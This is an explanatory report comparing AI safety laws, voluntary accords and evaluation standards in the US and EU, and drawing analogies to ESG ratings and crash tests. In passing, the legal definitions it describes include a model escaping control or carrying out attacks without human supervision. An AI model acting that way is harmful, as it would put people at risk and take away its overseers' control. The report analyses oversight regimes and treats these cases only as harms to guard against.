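California, New York and Illinois require much the same information from developers, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' comparison, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Their laws cover models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. Illinois will require frameworks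 from 2028.

The three states also share a definition of catastrophic risk. It covers a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have helped someone make or release a weapon such as a pathogen, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaped control. The definition is much narrower than FLI's idea of responsible conduct, but evaluators who adopted it would be looking for the same harms.

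The main benefit of these laws for company ratings is fewer gaps in the evidence. SaferAI had no score for six companies that promised a framework and never published one, but large developers covered by the laws must now publish theirs. These frameworks will still differ greatly. Illinois, for example, lists ten topics that a framework must address, such as how the company defines dangerous capabilities and protects its model weights, but each company decides how much risk is too much.

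Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will also require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, for example if they lose control of a model and someone is hurt. A public record of these incidents could be used to test AI ratings, as default records are used to test credit ratings. But the Act exempts the reports from freedom of information requests. The state's yearly summary, due from 2029, will contain only anonymised totals, so researchers won't be able to compare companies' incidents with their ratings.

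### Illinois will audit companies against their own promises

SB 315 is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. From January 2028, each developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's section on frameworks and disclosures. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

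Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have a large body of such standards, on matters such as gathering and documenting evidence. No comparable standard defines how dangerous a model has to be before its developer's precautions are inadequate, so two competent auditors could still apply very different tests.

The auditor judges whether the company has "substantially complied". The Act requires companies to follow frameworks they wrote themselves, so a company that promises more can more easily fall short. Suppose two developers each release a model whose safeguards fail against 20% of attacks. One had promised to hold back any model that failed against more than 10%, and the other had set its limit at 30%. The auditor would report a deviation at the first company but not at the second, although the models are equally vulnerable.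 A reader who treated these audits as safety grades would wrongly conclude that the second company's model was safer.

SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, doesn't require the auditor to test a model. That is why NPR could report well after the signing that no law yet required outside evaluations.

The audit reports should still be useful to other evaluators. They must describe the auditor's methods, the information it saw, its conflicts of interest and any material deviations. The company must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days, and must explain the nature of anything it redacts. SaferAI could then compare what a company promised with what an auditor found, which it can't do from frameworks alone.

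The penalties are small. Latham & Watkins put them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

### California regulates the evaluators

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating auditors as "independent verification organizations". The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets each applicant propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods.

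Two organisations could therefore hold the same designation and report very different failure rates for one model because they allowed the attacker different numbers of attempts. The law does require the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, to promote "consistency, comparability, and reliability". This might narrow the differences over time, but the law does not specify which test to use.

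The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the bill as a voluntary framework. Developers don't have to hire an organisation to assess their AI systems, and the state doesn't endorse the systems that are assessed. If a model harms someone, a court can treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

Earlier versions of the bill would have done much more to give verdicts a common meaning. In the oldest version described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify models as safe. If someone sued over an injury caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless evidence showed otherwise. A later version would have created a state commission to write the standards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer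 Protection, the standards would have had two tiers, a minimum for legal compliance and an advanced tier for systems that substantially exceeded it.

Certification would also have given developers a strong reason to look for the easiest certifier, because a certificate would have brought legal protection and several private certifiers would each have used their own requirements. The commission's two tiers would have avoided much of this problem, because every auditor would have worked to the same published standard. The final law includes neither certification nor the two tiers.

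The other law, AB 1405, covers anyone who sells audits of compliance with California law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 2029 these auditors must register with the state and list the standards they apply, such as those from the US standards institute NIST. They must also explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid. Few AI evaluators publish this now, so the registry could become a good place to compare their methods. Auditors must also follow widely recognised industry standards, but only where suitable ones exist.

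AB 1405 requires each report to state what the auditor couldn't assess and where the evidence had gaps. But the auditor gives the report to the company it audited, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it, so a company could publish only its favourable reports. Illinois avoids this for its own audits by requiring publication.

California's conflict-of-interest rule is broader than Illinois's. It disqualifies an auditor with any financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, while the Illinois rule mentions only a "financial interest", which the Act doesn't define. Accenture, which evaluates Anthropic and also sells services built on its models, would probably face closer scrutiny in California. Earlier drafts of the California law banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final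 version only bans them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

Neither law will do much to standardise public ratings. FLI and SaferAI don't audit companies for compliance with California law, so they can keep rating companies as they do now.

### The EU Code sends most of the evidence to the regulator

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. NPR reports that the Act recommends outside evaluation without requiring it. Companies that sign the Code, however, commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for severe risks. A company can skip this step if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for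 a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one.

The exception for a failed search could matter a good deal. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Latham & Watkins expect a similar shortage in Illinois, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety and AI researchers may never have done a formal audit.

The Code's general requirements for testing are that evaluations be rigorous and reproducible, and that evaluators make enough effort to bring out what a model can do. Much published research fails to meet these sensible requirements. But the Code doesn't specify a set of attacks, a number of attempts or a judge, so two companies could follow it and report results that aren't comparable.

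Signatories to the Code send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish summaries only where this is needed to assess or reduce severe risks. The AI Office can therefore compare companies using evidence that FLI and SaferAI never see. It may end up with the best-informed view of how developers differ, but the Code doesn't require it to publish ratings.

### The White House accord leaves standards to the companies

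On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an AI safety accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Crowell & Moring (2026), in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, says it is one page long. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of this.

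The accord barely specifies what the auditor should do or who counts as independent. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement sets up no common auditor and requires no single testing method. Six companies could each hire a different auditor with a different method and all keep their word. The promised reports go to each company's board, which helps the directors but gives outsiders nothing to compare.

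The White House AI accord might still lead to a shared standard. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits the companies to meet and "establish standards and best practices", and says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

After a meeting with officials in December 2026, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor could therefore start work a month before its client has settled the standards to be audited. The White House called them "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company may write its own.

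### Plans for an industry standards body

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that the talks grew out of an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can ban them from the industry.

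A single body that tested every leading model in the same way could standardise the tests, the evaluators and the verdicts, which would go further than any of the state laws. Whether it worked would depend on details that are unclear from the reports of the talks, such as whether the body would publish results for named models and whether a developer could release a model that failed.

The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. An AI body that companies could leave after a bad result would have much less power over them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing could become "a checkbox exercise" without measurement standards and mandatory repairs.

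Two other proposals from September 2026 would change who does the testing. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would require developers to host embedded evaluators. Elon Musk suggested that the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release. Musk's idea could be useful for comparing evaluators, since several companies would be testing the same model. But they would need to use at least some of the same tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not do when they tested each other's models in 2025.

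### NIST's guidance on running tests

NIST is working on how to test models, which the laws mostly leave out. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. It covers how to choose a benchmark that suits the evaluator's purpose, run it, and analyse and report the results.

Two evaluators who followed the guide would be more likely to report the settings that explain why their scores differ. They could still choose different benchmarks, and the guide sets no passing score. It also covers only automated benchmarks, but many of the largest differences between model test scores come from attackers who adapt to a model's replies.

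A companion NIST report on statistics distinguishes how a model does on a benchmark's own questions from how it would do on the wider range of questions they are meant to represent. Confusing the two is a common mistake in reading benchmark scores. Suppose a model always gives an unsafe answer to 20 of 100 requests and a safe answer to the other 80. Repeating the test will give 20% every time. But if those 100 requests are a random sample of the harmful things people might ask, the failure rate across all such requests could easily be 8 percentage points higher or lower. Two evaluators with different samples could report 15% and 25% without either making a mistake, and repeating their tests would not narrow the gap.

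CAISI also tests models itself. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the US government evaluate their new models before release. A single institute that ran the same tests on several companies' models would remove many of the differences described so far. The public would benefit only if the institute also published comparable results, and a government may prefer to keep findings about cyberattacks and weapons secret.

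### Europe's rules for ESG raters

The EU already regulates ESG ratings, which also differ between agencies. Under Regulation 2024/3005, which has applied since July 2026, ESG rating agencies need authorisation to operate in the EU, and the European Securities and Markets Authority supervises them.

The regulation deliberately lets agencies choose their own methods, but they must publish them. An agency that combines environmental, social and governance scores into one rating must disclose the weight of each. It must also say whether it is rating the risks a company faces, the company's effects on the world, or both. Other rules limit conflicts of interest, partly by restricting the sale of consulting services alongside ratings.

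It is too soon to know whether the rules help investors use ESG ratings better. They probably won't make the ratings agree, since most of the disagreement comes from what agencies count and how they measure it, and each agency can still decide both for itself. But the rules do give readers a better chance of finding out why two ratings differ.

SaferAI already discloses most of what similar rules for AI would require, but FLI would have to explain more about how it turns its reviewers' choices into a grade. A restriction on consulting might have kept SaferAI from advising G42 on a framework it later rated.

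### Crash tests fix the method

Car safety programmes go further and publish exactly how they crash each car, including the speed, the barrier and the dummies inside. Where AI tests use judges, these programmes use sensors in the dummies to measure the forces on the head, chest and legs, and the protocol specifies how to convert those readings into points. Two laboratories that follow the same protocol should therefore give a car much the same score.

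These crash-test scores also appear to reflect how safe cars are on the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, found that drivers of cars rated highest in one of its frontal tests were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated lowest. AI evaluators have no comparable figure for any of their ratings.

Even so, one programme's result can't replace another's. The US government's main frontal test drives the full width of the car into a rigid wall at 35 miles per hour, and the sudden stop strains the seat belts and airbags. In IIHS's moderate overlap test, 40% of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour, which is harder on the structure around the driver. A car can do well on one test and badly on the other, and because both protocols are public, an engineer can work out why.

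Scores from one programme can also lose their meaning over time. In 2005, Euro NCAP, the main European programme, gave the Fiat Punto five stars for protecting adults. In 2017, the Punto became the first car to get none, because Euro NCAP had raised its requirements and Fiat had not kept up. A buyer who compared the Punto's old stars with a newer car's would have been badly misled.

Carmakers can also prepare for a fixed test. In 2012 IIHS introduced a crash that hit only the front corner on the driver's side, and manufacturers strengthened their cars. In 2016 it tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had top ratings on the driver's side. Only one would have earned a top rating. AI developers could prepare for a fixed set of jailbreaks in the same way.

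The table compares the two precedents with the measures for AI.

| Measure | Disclosure | Testing | Evaluators | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frameworks, model reports and redacted audits | General auditing standards only | Must be competent and financially independent | Compliance with the Act and the company's own framework |
| California SB 813 | Evaluators summarise their methods for the state | Each evaluator proposes its own | Voluntary state designation | Not defined |
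| California AB 1405 | Auditors list the standards they use | Recognised standards, where they exist | Registration and independence rules | Not defined |
| EU Code of Practice | Mostly to the AI Office | General requirements for rigour | Qualified and independent, with exceptions | No common score |
| White House accord | Reports to company boards | Left to the companies | Independent, but not defined | Not defined |
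| NIST's draft guide | Advice on what to report | Advice on automated benchmarks | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU rules on ESG raters | Methods and weights | Left to each agency | Authorisation and conflict rules | Left to each agency |
| Crash-test programmes | Full protocols and results | Fixed within each programme | The programme or its laboratories | Fixed within each programme, until it changes |

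### Is it too early to set a standard?

The best argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows which tests predict harm. Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Tests also go out of date quickly, and a legislature would struggle to revise them as often as Stanford has revised its transparency questions. If a 2023 law had set a fixed list of jailbreaks to test, developers would have learned to block them by now, and passing would be weak evidence of safety.

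Waiting to set rules also has a drawback, because without them developers set the conditions for testing. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four, although the AEF-1 standard for evaluators says that at least 20 are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A legal minimum for testing time would help whichever tests turn out to be best, and so would a rule that evaluators report the number of attempts, the judge's error rates and the exact version of the model.

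The case against setting a standard early is therefore much stronger for verdicts than for disclosure or testing conditions. A regulator that set a pass mark now would have to guess where to put it. Requiring evaluators to publish what they did would take far less guesswork and would produce some of the evidence needed to choose a pass mark later.

### Could a standard be too low?

A standard based on what companies already do is likely to be low, since even their best commitments combined would score only 54% with SaferAI. A standard drawn from the current best practices of the White House accord's signatories would probably fall well short too.

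A low standard can do more harm than none if people mistake it for proof of safety. A hospital may accept a certificate instead of commissioning its own tests, and a developer that has already passed gains little by doing more. Legal protection for certified companies would make this worse, since a company could cite its certificate in court after an accident. Crash-test programmes limit the problem by giving several grades and raising the requirements every few years. California's abandoned two-tier plan would also have let developers earn recognition for exceeding the minimum.

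### Should developers help write the standard?

Developers are already helping to write the rules. The working groups under SB 813 must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Illinois lawmakers clarified who could do the audits and what the audits should cover after hearing concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, a group called Secure AI and the state's emergency agency, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Lawmakers also delayed the effective date from 2027 to 2028. The clarifications may well have improved the law, since auditors need to know what to check, so Anthropic's involvement alone isn't evidence that it got weaker rules.

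There are good reasons to include developers in writing a standard. Their engineers know how the models work and which tests are practical, and without their help a standard could demand measurements that nobody can make. Competitors will also object if a rival proposes a test that suits its own models. But all developers share an interest in a standard that is easy to meet, so competition between them won't protect the public from a weak one. Mistral's complaint about FLI suggests another danger. If only companies that keep their models on their own servers wrote the standard, they might require controls that an open-weight developer can't provide, even if those controls weren't the best way to reduce harm.

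The insurers who sponsored crash testing had a financial reason to fund tests that carmakers could fail, because insurers pay when cars protect people badly. The companies discussing an AI standards body have no such reason to fund a demanding test. Insurers, hospitals and other large buyers of AI would be better placed to insist on one, because they would bear more of the cost if a model passed and then caused harm.
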